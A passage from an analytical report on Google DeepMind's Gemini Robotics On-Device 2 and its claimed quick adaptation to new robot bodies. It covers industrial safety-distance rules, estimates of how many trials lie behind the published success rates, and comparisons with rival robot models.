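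Part 2 makes the integrator, whoever assembles the system, responsible for identifying hazards, estimating risks, adding protection and checking that it works. The risk assessment applies to a particular use, so replacing the robot or giving it a task with sharp, hot or heavy objects means revising the assessment and validating the affected safety functions again.

The rules for robots without a fence show why the body matters so much. If the robot has to stop before a person can reach it, the integrator calculates how far away the person must be when the system detects them. In simplified form, the distance is

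S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d + C

where v_h is the person's walking speed, usually taken as 1.6 metres per second, and v_r is the robot's speed towards them. The system takes t_r seconds to react, and the robot then takes t_s seconds to stop, travelling a distance d as it does so. C is a margin for sensor errors and outstretched arms.

Suppose the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot stops in another 0.3 seconds over 7.5 centimetres. The required distance is then 0.64 + 0.05 + 0.075, or about 0.77 metres, plus the margin. If a heavier robot takes 0.8 seconds and 20 centimetres to stop, it rises to 1.69 metres plus the margin. Keeping the old scanner settings with the new robot would leave people too little room, even if the model does the task perfectly on both robots.

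Reaction time is another reason not to rely on a large AI model for the stop. When Hansen and Xu asked ER 2 to find when an event happened in a video, its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. A person walks about 1.5 metres in that time, although the test wasn't about detecting people approaching a robot.

If an application allows contact between the robot and a person, the integrator has to measure the force and pressure on the actual system and compare them with the limits for each part of the person's body. For a trapped hand, the force limit is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms.

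The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, also covers digital modifications. Someone who changes a machine in a way the manufacturer did not foresee takes on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change creates a new hazard or raises a risk enough to require significant new protection. Adapting a VLA may count as such a change, depending on what the robot does afterwards.

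Developers can retrain a model often without repeating all the safety work if the protection doesn't depend on the model. Separate safety hardware can limit the arm's speed, force and working area, and the risk assessment can assume that the model may make any movement within those limits. A new checkpoint for a similar task then doesn't have to invalidate the assessment, but a new body will, because its stopping distances and contact forces are different. A factory that adapts On-Device 2 to an unfamiliar robot will therefore probably spend longer on safety work than on recording demonstrations and training the model.

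## What DeepMind measured on the SO101, Dexmate and Trossen robots

DeepMind has published success rates for two of the three robots in its July claim. The On-Device 2 model card plots how often an SO101 and a Dexmate robot completed their tasks as the model trained on more data from them. The final success rates were 53.3% on the SO101 and 75.6% on the Dexmate. The card has no figures for the Trossen robot.

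### The three robots

The robots differ widely in price and strength. Most of the specifications in the table come from Robotics Center's *SO-101 Technical Specifications*, the catalogue page *WidowX AI (Aloha Evolved)* and Humanoid.Guide's *Vega*, an unverified directory entry. DeepMind doesn't state which Trossen or Dexmate model it used, so the last two columns describe the most likely models.

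| | SO101 | Trossen WidowX AI | Dexmate Vega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joints per arm | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Gripper or hand | Simple gripper | Two-fingered gripper | Hand with 6 degrees of freedom |
| Payload per arm | About 0.5 kg | 1.5 kg | 15 kg |
| Price | From $130 per arm | $4,995.95 per arm, with wrist camera | $80,000 for the whole robot |

RobotStudio developed the SO101 with Hugging Face, and anyone with a 3D printer can make its plastic parts. Hackster.io's *Hugging Face Launches the SO-101* lists the price as $130. The arm reaches about 50 centimetres, and its payload varies with its pose and motor temperature. The cameras vary by kit, and RobotShop sells one with a gripper camera and an external camera.

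The SO101 is a single arm. DeepMind presumably used a pair, since Parada mentions the SO101 in a passage about bi-arm robots, but neither she nor the model card gives the number of arms. Recording demonstrations with leader arms would take two more. At $130 each, the four arms would cost about $520 before cameras.

Trossen Robotics sells two bi-arm kits built from its WidowX AI arm. The stationary kit has two working arms, two leader arms and four cameras in a fixed frame, and costs $23,995.95, according to Trossen's *Aloha Stationary AI Robotic Machine Learning Kit*. The other kit puts the same four arms on a mobile base with three cameras and costs at least $41,155.95, according to a Trossen brochure. The price list in Trossen's *WidowX AI* also includes single arms, so DeepMind could have used either kit or assembled its own robot.

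Dexmate's Vega is a human-sized upper body on a wheeled base. It stands 171 centimetres tall, weighs 135 kilograms and has 36 degrees of freedom, 12 of them in its hands. LatestLY reported a launch price of $89,999. According to Humanoid.Guide, Vega has depth cameras, a laser scanner for mapping rooms, ultrasonic sensors and force sensors.

On-Device 2 can probably use only some of this equipment, because its inputs are text, images and the robot's readings of its own body, which don't include a laser scanner's map. So when Parada claims that adaptation works with drastically different sensors, she most likely means different cameras in different places and different joint readings.

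### How new each robot was to the model

The base model wasn't trained on recordings from the robots in the graphs, but it may have been trained on recordings from similar robots. DeepMind hasn't listed the robots in On-Device 2's training data. The best indication of what they might be is the training data for Gemini Robotics 1.5, which came from ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms and the Apollo humanoid.

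The Trossen platform is closely related to ALOHA. The ALOHA robots use an older line of Trossen arms, which also have six joints and a two-fingered gripper. On both platforms, each command to a pair of arms consists of 14 numbers in the same arrangement. Trossen Robotics sells its stationary kit under the ALOHA name and credits the ALOHA project as the inspiration for its whole range. In *Bimanual vs Single-Arm Robot Manipulation for AI Research*, the company also reports working with Google DeepMind.

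The images may be similar too. On its shop page, Trossen advises customers to use a maple-coloured table because the models they want to adapt, including Gemini, were typically trained on recordings with such a table. It warns that a black or white table may require more demonstrations. Trossen gives no experimental evidence for this, but it is plausible, since π0 adapted badly to new surroundings when its vision part stayed frozen. DeepMind doesn't describe the table it used with any of the robots.

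On a Trossen robot, On-Device 2 therefore mainly has to learn different arm lengths, motors and gripper fingers. This makes the Trossen a weak test of whether the model can adapt to a very different body, so a high success rate on it would have been weaker evidence than the same rate on the SO101 or the Dexmate.

Vega resembles the training robots less closely. Each of its arms has seven joints, like Franka's, and its upright body puts the cameras and shoulders roughly where Apollo's are. But no robot known to be in the training data has both features.

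The SO101 is probably the least familiar of the three robots to the model. It has fewer joints per arm than ALOHA or the Franka arms, so it cannot copy some of their grasps, and its light plastic links and hobby motors move less precisely. These differences make it the best of the three for testing adaptation to an unfamiliar body, but they also make its results hard to interpret, because a weak arm may fail even when the model has learned the task well.

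### What the robots did on video

Google DeepMind illustrated the adaptation with six short clips of robots working without an operator. A two-armed robot puts books on a shelf, a Trossen arm moves a chess piece, and another arm clicks an "I am a robot" checkbox on a screen. The other clips show a robot stacking plates in a rack, an orange gripper sorting parts into a tray, and a kitchen seen from above.

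The tasks require different skills. The plate is thin and slippery and has to go into a narrow slot, while clicking a checkbox requires accurate pointing but no grasping. At least two of the tasks, the chess move and the checkbox, need only one arm. These two are evidence that the model can position an arm accurately, but they provide little evidence of how well it coordinates two arms.

The clips play at various speeds, so they are a poor guide to how fast the robots work. They also don't show how often the robots failed. A robot that succeeds in one run out of five can still provide a perfect clip. DeepMind gives no success rate for the Trossen in the announcement or the model card, so its clips are evidence only that the adapted model can do the task at least once.

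DeepMind also doesn't say whether the clips show tasks measured in the graphs. Shelving books may be one of the tasks behind the Dexmate curve, or DeepMind may have recorded that clip separately for the announcement.

### The two learning curves

Each graph in the model card covers one robot and plots the success rates of On-Device 2 and On-Device 1 against average hours per task. Google DeepMind's written description gives the success rates at both ends of each curve but not the corresponding hours.

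| Robot | On-Device 1, start and end of curve | On-Device 2, start and end of curve |
|---|---|---|
| SO101 | From 0.0% to 6.7% | From 6.7% to 53.3% |
| Dexmate | From 13.3% to 33.3% | From 24.4% to 75.6% |

The curves probably start at a small amount of data rather than none. If On-Device 2 had succeeded in 24.4% of runs on a Dexmate robot without any training on that robot, that would have been a much more impressive result for DeepMind to announce than adaptation within hours. The openly released models that Zha and colleagues tested on unseen arms without adaptation all scored zero.

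DeepMind concludes from the graphs that On-Device 2 learns faster than its predecessor and reaches a higher final success rate. The final rates directly support the claim about final success. On-Device 2 succeeded eight times as often as its predecessor on the SO101 and more than twice as often on the Dexmate.

A model learns faster if it needs less data to reach the same success rate. On the SO101, On-Device 2 started at 6.7%, which was On-Device 1's final rate. Taken at face value, the new model did as well with the least data as the old one did with the most. On the Dexmate, On-Device 2 started below On-Device 1's final rate of 33.3% and must have passed it as the amount of data increased. The less data it needed to do so, the stronger the evidence that it learns faster.

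DeepMind also doesn't say how the ends of the curves relate to the figures in its announcement. If the SO101 curve ends after the advertised "few hours", the robot succeeded about half the time with that much data. If the curve continues well beyond that, the success rate after a few hours was probably lower. DeepMind doesn't say whether either curve stays within 200 examples, or what success rate a robot must reach to count as adapted.

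### How many runs the percentages imply

DeepMind doesn't give the number of test runs. If every run counts as either a success or a failure, the smallest number of runs that fits the success rates in the SO101 graph is 15, since 1/15 is 6.7% and 8/15 is 53.3%.

For the Dexmate, the smallest number of runs that fits all four success rates is 45. With up to 45 runs, a rate of 13.3% is possible only with 15, 30 or 45. A rate of 24.4% is not possible with 15 runs, where the nearest rates are 20.0% and 26.7%, or with 30 runs, where they are 23.3% and 26.7%. With 45 runs, the four rates correspond to 6, 11, 15 and 34 successes.

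These counts are inferred. Multiples of 15 and 45 would also fit, and the calculation assumes that each point on a graph comes from the same number of runs. With these counts, the Wilson intervals for the final rates are as follows.

| Robot and model | Inferred successes at the end | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SO101, On-Device 2 | 8 of 15 | 30–75% |
| SO101, On-Device 1 | 1 of 15 | 1–30% |
| Dexmate, On-Device 2 | 34 of 45 | 61–86% |
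| Dexmate, On-Device 1 | 15 of 45 | 21–48% |

The improvement over On-Device 1 is very unlikely to be luck. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one measured would appear in about one test in 70 on the SO101 and fewer than one in a thousand on the Dexmate.

The size of the improvement is much less certain. Newcombe's method combines two Wilson intervals into one for the difference between the rates. If p₁ and p₂ are the higher and lower rates, l₁ is the lower limit for p₁ and u₂ is the upper limit for p₂, the smallest plausible difference is

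p₁ − p₂ − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

For the SO101, this is

0.533 − 0.067 − √(0.232² + 0.232²) = 0.14

The opposite limits give the largest plausible difference, 0.69, so On-Device 2 could be 14 to 69 percentage points better than On-Device 1 on the SO101. On the Dexmate, the range is 22 to 58 points.

The starts of the curves are even less informative. On the SO101, On-Device 2 would have had one success and On-Device 1 none. On the Dexmate, On-Device 2's 11 successes and On-Device 1's 6 give overlapping intervals of 14–39% and 6–26%. The new model may have started out better, but these numbers can't establish that. With the least data, it also matched the old model's final rate on the SO101, but that comparison rests on a single success by each model.

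If DeepMind ran three times as many trials on the SO101, or 45 at each point, the interval for On-Device 2's final rate would narrow to 39–67%. That would still be too wide to tell whether the robot succeeds more often than it fails.

### What an average of 53% or 76% can hide

An average per robot doesn't show how well the robot did each task, which matters to someone who wants it for a single job. If the 45 Dexmate runs were divided equally among three tasks, the 34 successes could be split 12, 11 and 11, and the robot would have done all three fairly reliably. They could also be split 15, 15 and 4, and it would have succeeded every time at two tasks and mostly failed at the third.

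On-Device 2 did better on the Dexmate than on the other robot, but the intervals of 61–86% and 30–75% overlap, so the gap may be chance. If it is real, the Dexmate's tasks may have been easier, its arms more capable, or its body more similar to those the model had trained on. On-Device 1 also did better on the Dexmate, with 33.3% against 6.7%, so the difference probably doesn't come only from the newer model's training on several kinds of robot.

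Neither robot's final success rate is high enough for unsupervised work. If a job required three such tasks in a row, and each succeeded independently at the robot's average rate, the Dexmate would complete the job 43% of the time (0.756³) and the SO101 15% of the time (0.533³).

Retries would help if the robot detects its failures and the objects remain within reach, unlike a plate dropped on the floor. If a second attempt were as likely to succeed as the first, allowing one would raise the success rate for a single task to 94% on the Dexmate and 78% on the SO101.

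### What DeepMind left out

DeepMind doesn't list the tasks, which is the most important omission. Putting a block in a wide bin and sliding a plate into a rack can both take 30 seconds to demonstrate, but the plate requires much more precision. DeepMind also doesn't state what counted as success, how long the robot had, or how far the test objects were from their positions in the demonstrations. A success rate of 53.3% would be impressive for new objects in new places, but rather poor for objects in the positions used in the demonstrations.

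The card doesn't give the number of robots or training runs either, so the true uncertainty may be greater than the Wilson intervals show. The number of robots matters most for the SO101, because hobbyists assemble these arms by hand from printed parts, and two of them can differ noticeably in stiffness and calibration.

DeepMind compared On-Device 2 only with its own previous model. This supports the claim of progress, but without results from a small model trained from scratch on the same demonstrations, we can't tell whether On-Device 2 needed its earlier training to reach 53.3%. In Cowling's study, a small model like this overtook π0.5 on one simple SO101 task once it had 100 demonstrations, although DeepMind's tasks may have been much harder.

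Adapting a rival VLA with the same recordings would have shown whether quick adaptation is special to DeepMind's model. Having a skilled person control the arms would have shown how many failures were due to the hardware, particularly on the SO101, where the model succeeded in 53.3% of runs. If the person succeeded in only 60% of runs, the model would be close to the hardware's limit, but if the person succeeded every time, most of the failures would be due to the model.

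The card also reports no tests by an outside laboratory. DeepMind's experiment would be easiest to repeat on the SO101, since its design is public and four arms cost a few hundred dollars, but DeepMind provides the model only to trusted testers. A tester would also need the task descriptions, and preferably the original recordings, to check the published rates rather than measure new ones on different tasks.

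### Limits on tasks and joints

Google DeepMind says in the model card that On-Device 2 has limited ability to generalise to tasks unlike those in its training data, and limited ability to control robots with many degrees of freedom.

The first limitation doesn't contradict the adaptation results, because demonstrating a task adds it to the training data, and the card describes the model as competitive with larger ones on such tasks. The limitation does, however, restrict what a buyer gets from a few hours of recording. A robot that has learned to stack plates from demonstrations may also cope with a slightly larger plate or a reworded instruction, but the buyer shouldn't expect it to load a dishwasher.

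According to the card, DeepMind tested the model beyond its demonstrations, with changes of scene, instruction and movement, and with instructions for tasks outside the training data. The card gives no results for these tests and doesn't specify whether the SO101 and Dexmate were among the robots used. On the product page, Google DeepMind writes that On-Device 2 "can also adapt to a variety of new objects and situations", but gives no figures.

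The limit on degrees of freedom matters most for the Dexmate. If DeepMind used a Vega and controlled all 36 degrees of freedom, the robot would clearly be the kind covered by the card's warning, and 75.6% would be a surprisingly good result. DeepMind more likely kept the base, torso and head still and controlled only the arms and hands. Two seven-joint arms with Vega's standard hands have 26 degrees of freedom. With simple grippers instead, they have 16, only two more than ALOHA.

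Results for DeepMind's larger, flagship model suggest that the choice of hand could matter a lot. Humanoid.Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives success rates with two-fingered grippers on a pair of Franka arms of 74.2% for general picking and placing, 78.9% for packing tools into kits and 89.6% for precise insertion. With five-fingered hands on the Apollo 2 humanoid, the same model tied a rubbish bag in 44% of runs, sealed a ziplock bag in 40% and used a dustpan in 32%, according to Google DeepMind.

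The tasks for the many-fingered hands were different and probably harder, so the hands may not account for the whole gap. But DeepMind describes work with such hands as still challenging, and the flagship model is more capable than On-Device 2. A laboratory whose robot has many-fingered hands therefore has little reason to expect 75.6% from On-Device 2 after a few hours of demonstrations, unless DeepMind confirms that the Dexmate it tested had such hands.

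## How the result compares with earlier and rival adaptations

DeepMind had adapted its robot models to new bodies twice before July 2026, and several other laboratories have adapted theirs. These results help readers judge On-Device 2's success rates of 53.3% on the SO101 and 75.6% on the Dexmate, although almost no two tests used the same tasks.

### DeepMind's earlier adaptations

The original Gemini Robotics model learned to control robots from data recorded on ALOHA 2 robots. The Gemini Robotics Team's technical report, *Gemini Robotics* (March 2025), describes training it further on "a small amount of data" from two other robots: a pair of Franka arms with simple grippers and the Apollo humanoid with five-fingered hands. The team doesn't say how many demonstrations or hours this took.

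The team tested the Franka arms on four industrial tasks: passing a roll of tape from one arm to the other and hanging it on a wall, pushing a British plug into a socket while one arm held the socket still, and fitting each of two kinds of belt around pulleys. One belt required pushing a handle with roughly 40 newtons of force. The team ran 20 trials per task, with the objects placed much as in the demonstrations. The average success rate was 63% (95% Wilson interval 52–72%).

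Small models that the team trained from scratch, one for each task, succeeded in 60% of runs, so the earlier training on ALOHA gave the new robot no measurable advantage under familiar conditions. When the team moved the objects or replaced them with different ones, the adapted model succeeded in 24% of runs, compared with 10% for the small models. Because success rates can drop this much when conditions change, the rates in the On-Device 2 model card are hard to interpret without the test conditions, which the card doesn't give.

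For Apollo, the team shows the humanoid packing a lunch bag but gives no success rate.

On-Device 1 followed in June 2025. According to Parada, DeepMind trained it only for ALOHA and then adapted it to a pair of Franka FR3 arms and to Apollo. She reports that the Franka robot folded a dress and assembled industrial belts, and that Apollo handled objects it had not encountered before. Neither her announcement nor Google's model card gives a success rate for either robot.

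A year later, DeepMind's July graphs showed On-Device 1 with a success rate of 6.7% on the SO101 and 33.3% on the Dexmate. Few readers of the 2025 announcement would have expected such low rates, since DeepMind had already adapted the model to a humanoid. This is a good reason to be cautious about the Trossen robot, for which DeepMind has again published clips but no success rate.

### Learning a new task on a familiar robot

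Many of the most impressive figures for fast learning come from teaching a model a new task on a robot it was already trained on. This is usually easier than learning a new robot, because the model has already learned how its commands move the arms.

The Gemini Robotics Team tested this with eight short tasks on ALOHA 2, including drawing a playing card and sealing a food container. With at most 100 demonstrations per task, the model's success rate exceeded 70% on seven tasks and reached 100% on two, with ten runs for each measurement. The team says 100 demonstrations amount to 15 minutes to an hour of recordings, depending on the task. At that rate, 200 demonstrations would last between half an hour and two hours, which roughly fits the interpretation that "a few hours" means hours of data.

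For longer tasks, such as folding an origami fox or packing a whole lunch box, the model trained on far more demonstrations, 2,000 to 5,000 per task. It succeeded in 79% of runs on average across six such tasks. Long tasks took this many demonstrations even on a familiar robot, so the "fewer than 200" in the July claim almost certainly refers to short tasks.

On-Device 1 averaged about 68% on seven tasks with fewer than 100 demonstrations, according to Parada's chart. The full-size model reached 80%, and the best earlier on-device model about 53%. She doesn't name the robot, but the tasks she lists are among those the team had used on ALOHA 2.

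If the robot was ALOHA, On-Device 1 did at least twice as well on its own robot as on either new robot in the July graphs. The tasks differed, so the new bodies may not explain the whole gap. On-Device 2's 75.6% on the Dexmate is about as good as On-Device 1's result on its own robot, which would be a considerable improvement if the tasks were similarly difficult.

Robots can now learn new tasks from even less data. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* gives an average success rate of 83% on ten short tasks after training on about 50 demonstrations of each, or five minutes of recordings. With a single demonstration as a prompt and no further training, the rate was 59%. These figures don't include learning a new body, so comparing the five minutes with DeepMind's few hours would be misleading.

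A model can also learn a task on one familiar robot and perform it on another. *π0.7* (2026), from Physical Intelligence, describes a model that folded shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, although the company had recorded no folding with them. Most of the folding data came from a smaller, lighter two-armed robot. The model succeeded in 80% of runs, and ten expert operators succeeded in 80.6%. The operators had an average of 375 hours of experience with various robots, but they had also never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms.

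Operators of the small robot often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e, the model switched to gripping the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better. This transfer result is one of the strongest of 2026, but the model had already trained on the UR5e arms for other tasks. The transfer tests of Gemini Robotics 1.5 also used robots that the model had already trained on for other tasks.

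The *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) also tests transfer to a familiar robot. Its model receives a description of the robot's joints and dimensions. It learns the test tasks only on a Piper arm and has to perform them on the related Piper-X, on which it has previously trained for other tasks.

### Learning a new robot from demonstrations

The closest comparison with DeepMind's SO101 test is *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a benchmark of seven models on real SO101 arms. Each model trained on 50 demonstrations of a task and then attempted it about 30 times, with objects in random positions. Eight tasks used one arm and four used two.

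| Model | Pretrained on robot data | Success rate over all 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Yes | 47.6% |
| π0 | Yes | 35.1% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Yes | 29.4% |
| Diffusion Policy | No | 26.7% |
| ACT | No | 19.2% |
| MolmoAct 2 | Yes | 18.9% |
| SmolVLA | Yes | 15.0% |

On the two-armed tasks alone, π0.5 succeeded in 52.1% of runs, almost exactly On-Device 2's final rate on the SO101. The four tasks had 200 demonstrations in total, but π0.5 was trained on each task separately, resulting in four specialised models. It is unclear from the benchmark whether π0.5 had been trained on SO101 arms before.

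Earlier training doesn't guarantee a good result, even when it includes recordings from the same family of arms. SmolVLA had such training, yet it is at the bottom of the table, below Diffusion Policy and ACT, which started from scratch. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) reports that SmolVLA's pretraining used 481 datasets from the LeRobot community, most of whose datasets come from these arms. *ArmnetBench v0.1* cautions that the rates depend on its training settings, so another team might get better results from SmolVLA.

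π0.5, the best pretrained model, still did worse than Diffusion Policy on some tasks. It opened the door of a lamp in 23% of runs, compared with 73% for Diffusion Policy. But it passed a cube from one arm to the other in 86% of runs, compared with 13% for Diffusion Policy.

Nvidia's GR00T models show how much a better base model can improve adaptation. In *GR00T N1.5* (2025), Nvidia trained GR00T N1 and N1.5 on the same 1,000 demonstrations from Unitree's G1 humanoid, which it doesn't list among the robots in the original training data. The robot had to put whichever of two toy fruits it was asked for on a plate. N1 succeeded in 44.0% of runs and N1.5 in 98.8%. With five unfamiliar objects, N1.5 reached 84.2%. On-Device 2 likewise improves on On-Device 1 as a base for adaptation.

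Nvidia used 1,000 demonstrations for the G1, five times DeepMind's upper figure of 200, on what looks like a simple task. It doesn't report how well the model would have done with 200, so its result isn't evidence that 1,000 were necessary.

Other researchers have used much less data. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) introduces DreamZero, a model that predicts future camera images and the movements that go with them. The researchers trained it on about 500 hours of recordings from AgiBot's G1, a two-armed robot. They then adapted it to the YAM, another two-armed robot, with 55 demonstrations of 11 tasks, which lasted about 30 minutes in total. The adapted model followed instructions to pick up and place objects that weren't in the demonstrations, such as teddy bears and pumpkins.

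The researchers suggest two reasons why so little data was enough. Both robots have two arms with similar grippers, so they look alike on camera. The model has also already learned how objects move, so it mainly has to learn which YAM movements produce the images it predicts. Their paper gives no success rate for the YAM in its text, so it is hard to tell how well the adaptation worked.

DreamZero also shows that training on many robots isn't necessary for every kind of model. DreamZero, which isn't a VLA, trained only on AgiBot recordings and averaged 62.2% task progress on familiar tasks with new objects and surroundings. The best VLA in the comparison averaged 27.4%, even though it had trained on thousands of hours of data from many robots before training on the same AgiBot data. VLAs without that first stage made almost no progress, so the data from many robots did help them.

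Ten demonstrations may be useful for very simple movements. *UniLatent* (2026) describes moving a model from an xArm to a Franka arm with ten new demonstrations per task. The tasks were closing a drawer, closing a box lid and wiping a table, none of which requires a precise grasp.

### New robots without new demonstrations

Some developers now aim to avoid recording anything on the new robot. In October 2026, Dream Labs, a company founded by DreamZero researchers, announced Dream-1 in *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026). The company writes that the model can control unfamiliar two-armed robots with simple grippers without any demonstrations recorded on them. If this works reliably, it would be a bigger step than adaptation within hours.

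The published evidence consists largely of selected clips, including up to five runs on each of 27 simulated robots. Clips from outside testers, including Hugging Face, show that the model has worked at least once for other people. Dream Labs describes the results as "early signs". 吕 (2026) reports in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子* that Dream-1 averaged 59% in the company's evaluation. This is a benchmark score, not a success rate in factories or homes. 吕 adds that the company offers to train a custom model on a few demonstrations when the standard one isn't good enough, so even the developer with the boldest claim expects some robots to need adaptation.

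Simulation can replace recordings from the physical robot, but someone may still have to record demonstrations in the simulator. Hickok built a simulated copy of an SO101 setup and recorded 3,629 demonstrations, totaling 18.5 hours, by steering the virtual arm. Galaxea 0.5, one of the models he trained on them, succeeded in 24 of 45 runs (53%) with a physical arm in an unfamiliar room. When the language model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the control code and Galaxea 0.5 controlled only the grasping, the robot succeeded in 29 of 45 runs. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

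The physical arm needed no demonstrations, but people spent several times longer recording simulated ones than DeepMind's "few hours", if that means hours of data. Other owners of SO101 arms can also reuse the simulated recordings.

Many-fingered hands, probably one of On-Device 2's weaknesses, can also perform tasks without demonstrations made with those hands. In *KITE* (2026), a Wuji hand performed four tasks that its model had learned from demonstrations with a two-fingered gripper, a human hand or a different robot hand. It succeeded in 80% of runs at both placing objects and pressing keys, 70% at turning a nut and 60% at pumping bottles. Each task had only ten runs, so even the 80% results have 95% confidence intervals of 49–94%.

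Models still tend to fail on a new robot body unless they use methods designed for transfer. *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) compares models on five simulated arms absent from their training. General-purpose VLAs almost never succeeded, and earlier methods for moving between robots reached a success rate of at most 33.0%. The paper's own model averaged 80.2%. It uses the positions of the objects and the gripper and ignores joint readings, so it needs software that can locate every relevant object in three dimensions.

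*SkelWAM* (2026) found a similar gap across ten unfamiliar robots. A standard model that predicts both images and movements succeeded in 0.4% of runs, while a version guided by a skeleton of the robot reached 43.3%. The skeleton helped much less on long tasks, where the success rate was 18.0%.

These failures make a few hours of demonstrations seem worth collecting. DreamZero, a model of the same general kind as the one that reached 0.4%, could follow instructions on a new robot after training on 30 minutes of recordings, although the new robot was unusually similar to the one it was first trained on.

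### Which results can be compared

The table covers robots that were new, or probably new, to the model. "Developer" means the people who built the model also tested it. The outside testers took models that others had built and trained them on the new data themselves.

| Model and robot | Difference from the training robots | New data | Tasks | Success rate | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-Device 2, SO101 | Fewer joints, weaker arms | Not disclosed for this rate | Not disclosed | 53.3% | Developer (Google DeepMind) |
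| On-Device 2, Dexmate | New combination of arms and upright body | Not disclosed for this rate | Not disclosed | 75.6% | Developer (Google DeepMind) |
| Gemini Robotics, two Franka arms | Seven joints per arm instead of six | "A small amount" | 4 | 63% | Developer (*Gemini Robotics*) |
| π0.5, two SO101 arms | Not stated | 50 demonstrations per task | 4 | 52.1% | Outside testers (*ArmnetBench v0.1*) |
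| π0.5, one SO101 arm | Not stated | 25 demonstrations | 1 | 70% | Outside tester (Cowling) |
| GR00T N1.5, Unitree G1 | Different make of humanoid | 1,000 demonstrations | 1 | 98.8% | Developer (Nvidia) |
| DreamZero, YAM | Similar arms and grippers | 55 demonstrations, about 30 minutes | 11 in the new data | No figure in the text | Developer (*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*) |
| Galaxea 0.5, one SO101 arm | Not stated | 3,629 simulated demonstrations, none on the physical arm | 4 | 53% | Outside tester (Hickok) |
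| KITE's model, Wuji hand | Different hand | No demonstrations | 4 | 60–80% | Developer (*KITE*) |

The closest comparison is between On-Device 2 and π0.5 on two SO101 arms. The hardware design is the same, assuming DeepMind also used two arms, and the amounts of data may be similar. On-Device 2 scored 53.3%, with a confidence interval of 30–75% if DeepMind ran 15 trials, and π0.5 scored 52.1%, with an interval of 43–61%. These intervals are so wide that On-Device 2 could be much better or much worse than π0.5.

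The choice of tasks is an even bigger problem. π0.5 succeeded in 46 of 59 runs (78%) on its two best two-armed tasks, folding a tea towel and passing a cube. On the other two, putting a candle in a lantern and opening a lamp door, it succeeded in 16 of 60 (27%). A tester who chose only two of these four tasks could have reported either figure for the same model, robot design and number of demonstrations. DeepMind hasn't named the tasks behind its 53.3%, so nobody can tell which figure to compare it with.

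For the same reason, GR00T N1.5's 98.8% doesn't show that it adapts better than On-Device 2. It was tested on one pick-and-place task, while the original Gemini Robotics model had to fit belts around pulleys. Cowling's only task, putting a ball in a basket, was also simpler than most tasks in *ArmnetBench v0.1*, which may explain why π0.5 did better on Cowling's task with half as many demonstrations.

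Comparisons within one study are more reliable because the tasks, robot and data stay the same. They support three claims: On-Device 2 adapts better than On-Device 1, GR00T N1.5 adapts better than N1, and π0.5 learns more from 50 demonstrations on SO101 arms than the other six models. None of these studies compares On-Device 2 with a model from another company.

### How unusual the July claim is

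By the middle of 2026, it was not unusual to adapt a model to a new robot within a few hours or with fewer than 200 examples. DreamZero had adapted to the YAM robot using 30 minutes of recordings five months before DeepMind's announcement. *ArmnetBench v0.1* gave even models without any earlier training only 50 demonstrations per task, and ACT and Diffusion Policy learned some tasks fairly well from that much data. The small number of examples should therefore be judged together with how often the robot succeeds afterwards, and on which tasks.

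On-Device 2 runs on the robot's own computer, unlike some of its rivals. DreamZero needs two of Nvidia's GB200 data-centre chips to produce new movements seven times a second, and users reach Dream-1 over the internet. But π0.5 can also run on a small computer for robots, as Jetson AI Lab's tutorial shows, and its success rate on two SO101 arms was close to On-Device 2's.

Google DeepMind's result stands out more for the range of robots. The company reports adapting one small model to a hobbyist's arm, a research arm and a human-sized upper body on wheels, none of which the base model had been trained on. Most of the other studies that used new demonstrations adapted a model to a single new robot. DeepMind also measured success with different amounts of data on two of its three robots, using the previous model as a baseline. Nvidia compared two generations of its model with 1,000 demonstrations,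 but did not publish how their success on the G1 grew with the amount of data.

The improvement between generations is also large. On-Device 1 scored 6.7% on the SO101, about 45 percentage points below π0.5's two-armed average, though differences in the tasks may account for part of that gap. On-Device 2 brought DeepMind's small model roughly level with an openly released model from 2025 on similar arms. On present evidence, this is a big advance for DeepMind but probably not a lead over the rest of the field in how little data a new robot needs.

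## How far quick adaptation supports one model for every robot

DeepMind wants to "build the intelligence layer that can be used by every robot", as Parada puts it in The Star's *Google unveils Gemini AI for robots struggling with dexterity* (2026). That goal is much broader than a small model that adapts to two-armed robots. The layer is presumably the software between a person's instruction and the robot's motors. Robots could share that software in at least three ways.

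| Way of sharing | What the robots have in common | What each robot has of its own | DeepMind's main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | One trained VLA | Only its hardware and the code that connects it | Flagship VLA on Apollo 2 and on a pair of Franka arms |
| Adapted copies | A base model | A copy of the base model with further training | On-Device 2 on the SO101, Dexmate and Trossen robots |
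| Shared planner | An ER model | A controller, possibly from another company | ER 2 with Boston Dynamics' robot Spot |

Adaptation within hours most directly supports the idea of adapted copies of the model, because DeepMind very probably produced such copies in July. It is weak evidence that one set of weights could control any robot. It also has little to do with the planner, which doesn't need to learn a robot's joints.

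DeepMind tends to blur these possibilities. On its family page, it calls Gemini Robotics 2 "the intelligence layer to power any kind of robot", and The Next Web described the aim as one AI brain for every robot, which sounds like shared weights. For a buyer, shared weights would mean that a new robot could start work once an engineer had connected it and checked that it was safe. An adapted copy would require someone to record demonstrations first, and a shared planner would be useful only if the robot already had a working controller.

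### One set of weights on several bodies

The best evidence for shared weights comes from the flagship VLA. According to Humanoid.Guide, DeepMind used the same checkpoint on three set-ups: the Apollo 2 humanoid with SharpaWave hands, the same humanoid with Inspire hands, and Franka Duo, a pair of Franka arms with Robotiq grippers. The results varied a great deal.

| Robot and hands | Task | Success rate |
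|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
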